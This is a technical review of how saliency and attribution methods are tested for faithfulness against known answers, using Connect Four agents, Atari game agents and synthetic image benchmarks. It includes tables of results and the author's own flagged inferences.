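Shapley values and sufficient sets both require a function v(S) that gives an output for any subset S of the features. For a photograph, the experimenter has to construct this function by filling in the missing pixels. PI-50 provides it directly, at least as long as no more than half of the colours are hidden. If a* is the agent's preferred move on the full board s, and s⁽ˢ⁾ is the board with only the colours in S visible, then

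$$v(S)=P\big(a^*;\,s^{(S)}\big)$$

This is the probability that the agent still gives to its original move.

Ordinary Shapley values also need v for very small sets, which PI-50 never saw in training. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define partial Shapley values, which count only the orders in which a piece's colour is revealed after at least half of the others. These values still treat equivalent pieces equally and give zero to a piece that never matters, but they no longer add up to the total change in the output.

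The restriction changes how the method treats redundant features. Consider a large board where only two pieces matter. Like the two switches of the lamp, each gets an ordinary Shapley value of 1/2 whether the move needs both or just one. The partial value is about 3/8 if the move needs both, but only about 1/8 if either one is enough, because by the time one of them appears the other is usually visible already. Partial values can therefore distinguish the two cases, but they also push redundant pieces down the ranking. (This arithmetic is not in the paper.)

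Exact calculation is too slow for a full board, so Wäldchen and colleagues sampled about 26,500 orders, aiming for an error of at most 0.01 with 99% probability. Their formula holds only if each sampled contribution lies in a range of width 1. Contributions can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the guaranteed error is closer to 0.02 (this correction is not in the paper). That is still small compared with the score of about 0.3 that one would expect for each of three pieces that are all needed.

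The Frank-Wolfe method instead looks for a sufficient set, meaning at most k colours that bring v(S) as close as possible to its value on the full board. To make the search manageable, it allows fractional colours, such as a piece that is 0.4 red. These inputs are again off-distribution. Wäldchen and colleagues report that the fractional board almost always led to the right move, but rounding it to a real set of k pieces sometimes led to a different move.

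### The three pieces behind a winning move

Wäldchen and colleagues took their known correct answer from the last move of a game. They let the agent play against itself and collected 500 final boards on which its confidence in the winning move was at least 90%. The ground-truth mask contains the pieces, usually three, that form a line of four with that move. For each attribution method, they counted how many of the three highest-scoring pieces were in the mask.

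The agent finds a winning move 99% of the time when there is one, so it evidently detects the lines. But the lines are only a near ground truth, because they come from the rules of the game and the researchers didn't check which pieces the network used on each board. With PI-50, they could easily have checked this by hiding one piece of the line at a time, with everything else visible, and seeing whether the agent changed its move.

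Partial Shapley values found at least two of the three pieces on at least 75% of the boards. On a board with 20 pieces, three random picks would include at least two of them 4.6% of the time (this baseline is not in the paper). Including orders in which few or no colours were visible made the results worse for both PI-50 and PI-100.

The Frank-Wolfe masks did worse in general. With a small k, they found either all three pieces or none more often than with other settings. With a large k, many pieces received the maximum weight of 1, and the researchers broke the ties at random. This alone could give a good mask a low score. If ten pieces tie and all three pieces of the line are among them, three random picks will include at least two of those three only 18% of the time (again, this figure is not in the paper).

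The faster methods did best. Guided backpropagation, the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepShap, which adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values, all found the completed line much more often than Shapley sampling did.

A single move can also complete two lines at once. The ground-truth mask then contains the pieces of both lines, up to six instead of three. A mask that picks two pieces from one line and one from the other gets a full score, although it shows neither line completely. Guessing is also easier, since three random picks on a 20-piece board with six correct pieces include at least two of them 20% of the time. Wäldchen and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 boards were of this kind. Scoring these boards separately and requiring one complete line would be better.

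ML2R, a German research centre for machine learning, ran a similar experiment called "Explain Like I'm Connecting 4". Its researchers trained models on data from the game, produced explanations with several methods and compared them with the ground truth. The published description is one paragraph long and gives no results.

### Masks that play against each other

The second test is a tournament in which each team pairs an attribution method, the masker, with PI-50, the player. The masker receives the full board and explains the move PI-50 would make with full information. It scores each piece by adding the absolute scores in the two colour grids, then reveals the colours of the top-scoring half. The player receives only those colours and samples a move from its policy. The other team then does the same with the new board.

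Every pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. "Full board" shows the player everything, and "random" reveals half of the colours at random. The win rates come from slides for a conference talk by Wäldchen and colleagues.

| Method | Against full board | Against Frank-Wolfe | Against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | 26.3% | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 25.4% | 49.6% | 86.1% |
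| Frank-Wolfe | 29.4% | – | 84.8% |
| Plain gradient | 21.7% | 41.3% | 81.9% |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 22.6% | 41.4% | 80.5% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 16.7% | 39.7% | 81.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 25.8% | 67.6% |
| Random | 6.5% | 15.2% | – |

The first three methods are tied. Their win rates against one another were all within half a percentage point of 50%, and the standard deviations on the slides are mostly around two points. The next three won between 38% and 43% of their games against the top three. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, came last among the real methods. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest this is because adding noise to a board doesn't produce valid boards.

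The plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation finished almost level in their own match, at 51% to 49%. This is what one would expect if, on a network like this one, relevance propagation is close to input times gradient. A piece has a 1 in the grid for its own colour and a 0 in the other, so its relevance score is then just the gradient for its own colour. The plain gradient differs only by adding the gradient for the colour the piece doesn't have. (This explanation is an inference.)

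Illegal moves still occurred when the occupied squares were kept visible. Most pairings had them in 3% of games or less, but in some pairings the rate reached 6%.

The tournament scores masks on inputs close to those used to train the player, but Wäldchen and colleagues argue that all the attribution methods rely in some way on off-distribution inputs to compute the masks. The tournament also hides half of the colours, which was the maximum in PI-50's training, where the average was about a quarter. The hidden pieces were random in training, whereas a masker chooses them. There are 184,756 ways to hide half the pieces on a 20-piece board, so a method that searches through them could still find an unusual one to which the network responds oddly.

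### Why the two tests disagree

Frank-Wolfe masks share first place in the tournament but do poorly at finding the winning line. Wäldchen and colleagues explain that the method often picks pieces that suggest the right move for a different reason.

Suppose Red has pieces on the first three squares of the bottom row, Blue has pieces on the last three, and it is Red's turn. (This example is not in the paper.) Playing the middle column wins the game for Red and is also the only move that blocks Blue. A mask that reveals only the three blue pieces therefore leads the player to the right move, and does as well in the tournament as a mask that reveals the three red ones. But the blue mask scores zero out of three on the ground-truth task, because the correct answer contains only the red pieces.

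This may be why the Frank-Wolfe masks tended to include either all three pieces or none when k was small. A mask has to contain only one sufficient reason for the move, so if the optimiser selects the block, it can leave out the winning line. Either mask shows pieces that are enough for the move, but the ground-truth task counts only the winning line as correct.

Shapley values are penalized for a different reason on the same board. If either set of three pieces is enough for the agent to choose the middle column, all six pieces get equal credit, so the top three are a random selection and include at least two red pieces only half of the time. Sharing credit between the two sets therefore lowers the score, even if the network uses both.

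The tournament also requires a less precise ranking than the ground-truth task. On a board with 20 pieces, the tournament reveals ten, so a method that ranks the three pieces of the winning line fourth, fifth and sixth still shows the player the whole line. The ground-truth task scores only the top three pieces. It also uses only final moves, while most tournament moves involve no immediate win. These differences may partly explain why the plain gradient and relevance propagation did well at finding lines but only moderately well in the tournament.

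A mask could also help PI-50 win without being faithful to the network. A masker with perfect knowledge of Connect Four could hide the pieces that lead PI-50 into mistakes, and PI-50 might then play better than it would with the full board. Such a mask wouldn't explain the move that PI-50 would otherwise have made. Counting how often PI-50 repeats its full-information move would measure faithfulness more directly.

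Guided backpropagation is the most surprising winner, because Adebayo and colleagues had found that its masks for photographs barely change when the network's weights are made random. It may behave differently on a small board with 42 squares, or it may pick out pieces that are useful to any player. Computing its masks from a network with random weights and giving them to the trained PI-50 would help distinguish these possibilities. If PI-50 still won games with those masks, its wins would be little evidence that guided backpropagation's masks describe the network well.

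### Why Shapley values did badly

Wäldchen and colleagues expected Shapley values to do better, because the method has a clear theoretical basis and, with these agents, needs only the kind of inputs the agent saw in training. They attribute the poor performance to the agent's policy. When most colours are hidden, the best move is poorly defined, and PI-100's choices became essentially random on many boards. Training included a small bonus for spreading probability over several moves, but it was too weak to make the policy cautious.

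A policy can jump from one move to another even when little is at stake. Suppose that, with few colours visible, two columns offer winning chances of 51% and 50%. The agent may put nearly all its probability on the first. If revealing one more piece reverses the two figures, the probability of the first column can fall from almost 1 to almost 0, and the Shapley calculation will record a huge contribution from that piece. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

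This explains why the results got worse when the calculation included nearly hidden boards. It less convincingly explains why Shapley sampling did worse than the faster methods, because partial Shapley values with PI-50 exclude those boards. The shared credit described above could be another cause, though the paper doesn't test it.

As a remedy, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest explaining a value function, trained with Q-learning, which estimates the expected reward of each move. An agent that sees almost nothing can still give a sensible estimate, such as a 50% chance of winning. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) supports this with a proof. If the error is the squared difference, the best estimate from a subset C of the features is the average of the full-information estimate over all states that agree on those features:

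$$\hat u(s_C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S)\mid S_C=s_C\big]$$

The target is therefore well defined no matter how little the agent sees. But, as with SARFA, a mask that explains why a move is good may not explain why the agent preferred it.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

The other remedy in the Connect Four paper is to let a classifier answer "I don't know" when it has too little information. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds a system around this idea. It starts from a known weakness: training a mask-maker and a classifier together can produce a private code between them.

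In their example, a classifier must distinguish pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. The mask-maker could show a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. The classifier would soon learn this code and get every picture right, although neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands. PI-50 could not learn such a code because it trained with random masks.

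To prevent this, the system has three parts. Merlin selects features that should lead the classifier, Arthur, to the correct class. Morgana selects features from the same picture that should lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them sent a feature, and can answer "Don't know!" instead of choosing a class. If Merlin sends sea to signal a boat, Morgana can send sea from a picture of an island, so Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" when it receives only sea. Merlin then has to send features that distinguish the classes.

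Completeness measures how often Arthur is right with Merlin's features, and soundness measures how often Morgana fails to trick him into the wrong class. The paper proves that if Arthur fails on only a small share ε of the data, even against the best possible Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing at least 1 − ε of the data.

The exception for the remaining share matters, as another example from the paper shows. One class contains six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits, while the other contains six pictures of a single fruit and one of six fish. Each individual fish appears once in each class, so seeing it doesn't help identify the class. But if Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur misclassifies only two of the fourteen pictures. The paper calls this asymmetric feature correlation and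 includes it as a correction in a second theorem.

The experiments cover two small datasets, one of them MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The guarantee concerns how informative the selected features are about the class, so it is closer to the data-based answer than to the model-based one. It doesn't require Merlin to show every feature that matters, so on a Connect Four board where a move completes two lines, he could show only one.

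## Video games: testing masks by changing the game state

The rules of chess determine which pieces make a checkmate, but the rules of a video game don't determine which parts of the screen an agent used to choose a button. A good Ms. Pac-Man player watches the ghosts, but an agent may have learned to collect points without watching them. A faithful mask would then not highlight the ghosts.

In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) quotes Rupprecht and colleagues, who suspected in 2018 that their agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. When they let it play, it died mainly of suffocation. A mask derived from the game's rules would mark the oxygen gauge, but this agent may hardly have used the gauge.

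Comparing masks with human gameplay doesn't test whether they are faithful to the agent. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) scored its agents' masks against a dataset of human gameplay. This measures plausibility, and a faithful mask of the Seaquest agent would probably score badly.

The agent's output is also ambiguous. Many game agents estimate a Q-value, or expected reward, for each action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that this number combines the value of the state, V(s), with the advantage of the action, A(s, a):

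$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a)$$

The score display may show that a game is going well without helping the agent decide whether to move left or right. If covering the display lowers every Q-value by 5, the state's estimated value falls but the highest-ranked action stays the same, so the display belongs only in a mask that explains the value.

### Hint pixels that give away the expert's move

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that have one output for the choice of action and another for the value of the state. They blurred one small region of the screen at a time and made a separate mask for each output. For the choice of action, a region's score is

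$$S=\tfrac12\,\lVert z(I)-z(I')\rVert^2$$

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the region blurred, and z is the list of logits, the raw numbers that the agent converts into action probabilities. If a blur adds 2 to each of six logits, the probabilities stay the same, but the score is ½ × 6 × 2² = 12. SARFA was designed to avoid this problem. (This example is not in the paper.)

Greydanus and colleagues interpreted most of their masks by eye. In Pong, for instance, a mask made shortly before a winning shot marks the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats its predictable opponent.

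One experiment by Greydanus and colleagues has a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which showed an expert agent's most probable action, and then trained new agents to predict the expert's behaviour. For a control group, they set the hint pixels at random, so these agents had to learn from the game itself. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the masks differed clearly between the groups in all three games they tried.

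They also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. With plain videos, 11 students (35.5%) thought the control agent had the more robust strategy. When the same students saw the videos with masks, 18 (58.1%) thought so.

The experiment is good evidence that blurring can detect a feature on which an agent relies heavily. But Greydanus and colleagues judged the masks by eye, without scoring them, and didn't test gradient masks on the same agents. We also don't know how much the agents with useful hints still relied on the game. In some frames, their masks marked the ball as well as the hints. Marking the ball could be correct, because the hints gave only the expert's most probable action, and the ball may have helped to predict the rest of the expert's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues could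 have measured reliance on the hints directly by changing them to recommend a wrong action and counting how often the agent followed them.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues examined how other researchers use masks of this kind. In 11 of the 90 papers they started with, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used masks as evidence. Forty of the claims explained why the agent did something, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One of the three was the Seaquest case. The other two came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who placed an extra pellet next to their Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route to see whether it had memorised the route. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as before.

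Some claims would be hard to test. One paper said that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it isn't clear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims specify which objects the mask marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results.

To test such claims, they used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers change the game state, such as the position of an object or the number on the score display. The game then draws the screen from the new state as usual. This is a cleaner test than changing pixels. Moving the ball in Toybox shows the agent an ordinary ball in a new place, whereas blurring the ball creates an image the game would never produce, and the agent may react to the blur itself.

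They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. They tested three claims with three types of mask: gradient masks, Greydanus and colleagues' blur masks, and object masks, which cover whole objects with the background colour.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to aim at tunnels. A tunnel is a gap through the wall of bricks that lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. In the original frame, the mask strongly marked the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the mark should have moved with the tunnel. But the mark became weaker when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, also changed the pattern.

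The second claim concerned Amidar, where the masks often marked the score display as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic. They changed the displayed number in four ways and compared the reward and the masks with those from the unaltered game. All four changes affected the reward, typically because the agent died early, but the display's importance in the masks followed nearly the same course as before. The table shows the correlations between the changes in reward and the changes in the object masks.

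| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed at one number | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations are insignificant. Their own table shows the opposite, although the correlations are weak. Part of the correlation may also come from how they handled early deaths. They set the mask's score to zero after a death and kept the reward constant, which moves both away from the original game at the same time. (This last point is an inference.)

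The third claim was that enemies get higher importance scores when they are close to the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object masks showed this clearly for only one of the five enemies. The blur masks showed it for all five, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, the relationship almost disappeared for both types of mask. Something else that varies with distance in ordinary play, such as the enemies' position on the board, may explain the earlier correlations.

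None of the three claims held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use masks to form hypotheses and then test the hypotheses by experiment.

### A false claim can come from a faithful mask

The masks may still have been correct despite these results. Atrey and colleagues assumed that an agent should respond to a tunnel the same way wherever it is, but an agent that has nearly always seen tunnels in one place may have learned to respond to missing bricks only there. A faithful mask would then stop highlighting the tunnel when it moved, as theirs did. One could test the mask itself by filling in the tunnel in the original frame and checking whether the agent's action or value estimate changed.

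The Amidar experiment arguably supports the masks. They marked the score display as important, and changing the display changed the agent's results, so the agent did respond to those pixels. The importance scores didn't track the reward, but a faithful mask needn't track it, because an agent can depend as much on a misleading display as on a correct one.

Changing the game state also has limits of its own:

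- The new screen can still be off-distribution. In normal play, the Amidar score never starts at 3,000 and counts down.
- One change can affect several things at once. Moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy and which paths it can reach. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.
- Removing or moving one object at a time misses redundant objects, as in the chess position with two rooks.
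- Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on agents with memory.

A more direct check is to change an object and see whether the agents whose masks highlight it most also lose the most reward. Beylier, Selder and colleagues did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with ten agents for each of four learning algorithms. They made masks for a fixed set of frames and added up the mask scores within each object. In Breakout, about 60% of the total fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before.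 Altering the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any group.

This is better evidence of faithfulness than a mask that looks sensible, but it compares averages over many frames, so it can't show whether the mask for a particular frame is correct. A2C and PPO agents may also use the positions of the bricks without depending on their colour.

Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with a second ball. In one version, hitting the second ball earned nothing, but the masks gave it some weight. When the agents could reach only one ball, they sometimes went for the worthless one, so the masks seem to have reflected their behavior correctly. A benchmark that took its correct answer from the reward rules would have counted that weight as an error.

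### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues compared five methods that cover or alter parts of the screen: occlusion, blurring in the style of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME and RISE. RISE covers many random combinations of regions and scores each region by the agent's output when that region is visible. They tested the methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 frames from each game.

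One of their tests randomized the agents' weights layer by layer. Most methods responded as they should, but the blur masks changed little when only the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. Switching from blur to black made little difference, but scoring only the change in the chosen action's output, instead of the changes for all actions, helped. This fits the example above, in which the same change to every logit produced a high score.

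LIME's masks also stayed similar on one of the three similarity measures, but the cause was probably harmless. LIME divides each frame into the same patches every time, and that measure picks up the edges of the patches.

The other test was insertion, the reverse of deletion. It uncovers about 1.2% of the screen at a time, starting with the top-ranked pixels. The mask's grade is the area under the curve of the agent's output. Huber and colleagues ran the test with black pixels and with random pixels as the cover. They tracked the Q-value as a share of its full-screen value, to measure the value of the state, and the advantage of the chosen action. The table gives average grades for Ms. Pac-Man, and higher is better.

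| Method | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, random cover | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.54 | −0.52 | 3.08 | 1.23 |
| Blurring | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SARFA | 0.76 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| RISE | 1.10 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| LIME (best-known patches, SLIC) | 0.62 | −0.36 | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| Random mask | 0.85 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

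Huber and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide whether they want to explain the value of the state or the choice of action. SARFA did best for the choice of action, while occlusion and RISE were better suited to the value of the state. In Breakout, however, LIME did best on most measures. None of the SARFA masks they looked at marked the score display, which all the other methods regularly marked.

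They also recommend choosing a type of cover that is meaningful for the application. Occlusion did well in the table's black-cover columns because it used black to make its masks. When Huber and colleagues switched it to grey, its grade for the Q-value with random cover rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its grades with black cover fell to about the level of a random mask.

Random masks beat all five methods on the advantage with random cover in Frostbite and Space Invaders, even though Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that did well on insertion.

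The highest grades are suspicious too. Each Q-value curve ends at 1, when the whole screen is visible, so a curve that rises steadily to that point cannot have an area above 1. An average of 3.08 means that the agent often valued a partly black screen far more than the complete one, or that a few frames with tiny original values dominate the average. In either case, a higher grade doesn't clearly mean a more faithful mask. (This is an inference from how they scaled the curves.)

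### VisionMask: a network trained to produce masks

VisionMask, which Zuo, Khan and colleagues introduced in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), trains a second network to produce masks for a game agent. The agent's own weights stay fixed. For each frame, the second network outputs one mask per possible action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. If m is a mask, s the screen and r a background fill, the agent receives the mixture

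$$s'=s\odot m+r\odot(1-m)$$

Training has three aims. Only the mask for the chosen action should lead the agent to choose that action again. The part of the screen outside a mask should leave the agent undecided among all its actions. The masks should also stay small, since a mask of the entire screen would otherwise be an easy solution.

Zuo and colleagues say they want to limit only a mask's maximum size, but their printed formula penalises any difference between the average mask value and a target, so it also pushes very small masks to grow. If one small object decides the action, this penalty may make the network mark other pixels as well.

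They tested VisionMask in six environments, among them Super Mario Bros., three Atari games and a driving simulator. Their first measure of faithfulness was the share of frames in which the agent chose the same action when it saw only the masked screen. They also used deletion and insertion. These are the percentages for Super Mario Bros.:

| Method | Same action | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
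|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 18.9 | 38.0 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 16.9 | 56.4 | 20.2 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 55.6 | 21.4 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 23.6 | 49.0 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 20.4 | 67.6 |

Explainer is an earlier network that learns to produce masks for image classifiers. VisionMask did best on all three measures in every environment, except on deletion in Super Mario Bros.

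The first measure favours VisionMask because it is close to what the network learned to do. It also penalises masks with low values. If a blur mask ranks every object correctly but gives most of them values around 0.2, multiplying the screen by the mask makes them all nearly invisible. At the other extreme, a mask that shows the whole screen would score 100%. RISE reached 80.5% with masks whose values were almost the same everywhere. (These comparisons are inferences.)

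Deletion and insertion are less closely tied to the training, but they still show the agent screens unlike those it learned from. The fill affected the scores, as it did in Huber and colleagues' tests. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 67.5 on insertion and 20.4 on deletion with the game's background as the fill. With black, it scored worse on insertion (51.7) but better on deletion (16.8).

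None of the tests had a known answer, and Zuo and colleagues state that ground-truth explanations don't exist for these agents. Their closest substitute is a few examples in which they removed an object that VisionMask had marked. In one, Mario moves left to avoid a piranha plant, but jumps right when they remove it. This shows that the plant was essential in that frame. But they don't report how often removing a marked object changed the action, or how often removing an unmarked one did. In their user study, over 89% of the 63 participants found the masks helpful, which again measures plausibility.

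Testing VisionMask on an agent trained with hint pixels would be a natural next step, since at least one important region would be known in advance.

### Towards known answers for game agents

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide ground-truth masks for trained agents that play from the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tests Atari agents with simpler inputs that focus on the game's objects. If such an input hides the background completely, the background cannot affect the agent, so a correct mask must leave it blank. But this doesn't show which visible objects the agent uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents with object-based inputs coped better with changes in a game's appearance but still relied on shortcuts when its rules changed.

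In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) started with the game console instead of the agent. They built two software versions of the Atari 2600 and checked that both matched a standard emulator's memory and screen exactly in 64 games. They also made the console differentiable, so researchers can apply gradient methods to it and check the resulting attributions, because every step between the joystick and the screen is known.

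The first example is from Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon. The plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, which would suggest that the joystick has no effect. The gradient is zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number of columns, so a tiny change in the input doesn't move the cannon, just as a tiny change in a chess input doesn't remove a pawn.

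Maier and colleagues then replaced the whole-number position with a smooth blend between neighbouring columns when they calculated the gradient. The new gradient fell entirely on the cannon's edges and gave the correct direction for left and right. This result is not very surprising, because they applied the blend to the cannon's position, so the gradient was unlikely to fall anywhere else (an inference from the design).

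Maier and colleagues stress that they have not yet built a benchmark for explanations. They don't compare attribution methods, and the known mechanism is that of the console rather than a trained agent. But an emulator could help to produce correct masks for an agent. For a given frame, a researcher could remove each object from the game's memory in turn, redraw the screen and record whether the agent still chose the same action. The objects whose removal changed the action would form a mask of the features essential to the agent's choice in that frame.

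## Images built so that the deciding region is known

Since photographs have no game memory to edit, researchers can instead build images and decide which part of each one carries the information about its label. Benchmarks built this way differ in how tightly they control what the network can use.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random places into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination. Every image has an object label and a scene label, and BAM compares a network trained on the object labels with one trained on the scene labels.

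They then checked what each network relied on. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When plain grey replaced the scenes, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%. The objects therefore matter far more to the object network than to the scene network, as BAM's comparison of their masks assumes.

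Two other scores use only one network. For the scene network, Yang and Kim count how often a pasted object gets less weight than the piece of scene it covers. They also use an optimiser to find a dog-like patch that hardly changes any of the network's outputs, then check whether adding it also leaves the mask nearly unchanged. They found that some methods gave the less important feature the higher weight more often than others did, and that the ranking of methods depended on which score was used.

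The first of these two scores is open to doubt. Removing the objects raised the scene network's confidence in most images, so the objects did affect its output, if only by getting in the way. A mask that ignores signs could be right to mark them. (This is an inference from the accuracy checks.)

BAM also has a graded version, in which dogs appear in one to ten of the ten scene classes. A dog is a useful clue to a bamboo forest when dogs appear only in that class, and it becomes useless when they appear in all ten. When dogs appeared in one to six classes, the networks did 14 to 21 percentage points worse on bamboo forests without a dog than on those with one. When dogs appeared in seven or more, the difference was at most two points. The dog's importance therefore drops abruptly, so a method whose masks showed a smooth decline across the ten networks would be wrong.

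Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network could always classify these scenes from the background alone, even when the dog also identifies the class. The drop in the accuracy checks partly answers this objection, because it shows that some networks did use the dog. But even the network that had seen dogs only in bamboo forests recognised 78% of bamboo forests without one, so in many individual images the dog may not have been essential.

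### Mosaics and grids

A mosaic puts whole photographs side by side, which avoids pasting an object into a scene where it may not belong. The usual mosaic has four photographs, two from the class that the mask should explain and two from other classes. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) introduced the Focus score, which is the relevance mass of the two photographs from the target class, counting only positive weight.

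The paper also uses the score to look for biases in the network. It picks out pairs of classes with low scores, and a person then inspects the masks for the best and worst mosaics. Two of the printed examples score 0.8474 and 0.5960. If the target photographs fill half of the mosaic, a mask spread evenly over the image would score 0.5, which is not much below the lower of the two.

A low Focus score doesn't show whether the mask or the network is at fault, because a faithful mask also scores badly if the network responds to the wrong photographs. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends Focus to negative weights so that it evaluates methods that produce them more completely, but a low score still has the same two possible causes.

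*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses it with experiments that change the network. In the ordinary grid test, GridPG, the network processes all the photographs together, and any of them can affect the score. In a stricter version, DiFull, the convolutional layers process each photograph separately and each result goes to its own classification head, so the other photographs cannot affect the score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a third version, DiPart, as a more natural setting with only partial control.

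On GridPG, every backpropagation-based method did poorly when it traced the score back to the first layer, and better at later layers. On DiFull, these methods put nearly all their weight on the correct photograph at every layer. This is less impressive than it sounds. If a pixel has no route to the score, its gradient is exactly zero, so these methods could hardly have marked it. The contrast does suggest that some of the weight they misplaced on GridPG was real influence from the other photographs, although it could also have been noise that DiFull confines to one photograph. (Both points are inferences from the design.)

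DiFull reveals more about class-activation maps (CAMs), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. When the grid contained two photographs of the same class, nearly all of these methods marked both. This is clearly a fault in the methods, because only one photograph could affect the score. Grad-CAM gives each filter's responses a single weight for the whole image, so it can't distinguish two places where the same filter responds. At the final layer, the only exception was Layer-CAM, which weights each position separately.

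### Questions about rendered scenes

A designer who renders a scene from scratch knows where every object is. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes to test explanations of a network that answers questions about the scenes. Each question concerns particular objects, so the correct mask for an image depends on the question, and a method that outlines everything in view would do badly. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons.

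The question determines which object the answer depends on, but the network may need others to find it. To answer "What colour is the small cube?", it has to establish which of the objects is a small cube, and it may do so by comparing sizes. A faithful mask could then include some of the larger objects. (The example is not in the paper.)

### Marks that the network has to use

Suppose a researcher stamps a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer. A network can now detect cancer from the watermark, but it can also ignore the watermark and learn the medical signs. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making the medical signs unreliable. They keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the mark according to the new label. Without the mark, no network can expect an accuracy above

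$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With r = 0.5, the new labels are random and only the mark predicts them, so a network that does better than chance must be using the mark.

As in XAI-TRIS, the correct mask covers every place where a mark could have appeared, because a network can also use a mark's absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks often treat only the watermark that is present as the correct region, so they may count correct masks as wrong.

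One experiment used 100 ResNet-34 networks, each trained on photographs of two similar bird species, with r = 0.5. The mark was a watermark or a local change in blur, brightness, hue or pixel noise. Seventy networks exceeded 95% test accuracy. The chance of exceeding 95% by guessing on 200 test images is below 10⁻⁴³ (this calculation is not in the paper).

Nearly all of a correct mask's weight should therefore fall on the altered region. None of the five methods (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the weight there, but a mask spread evenly over the image would have averaged 40%, because that is how much of the image the altered regions covered on average.

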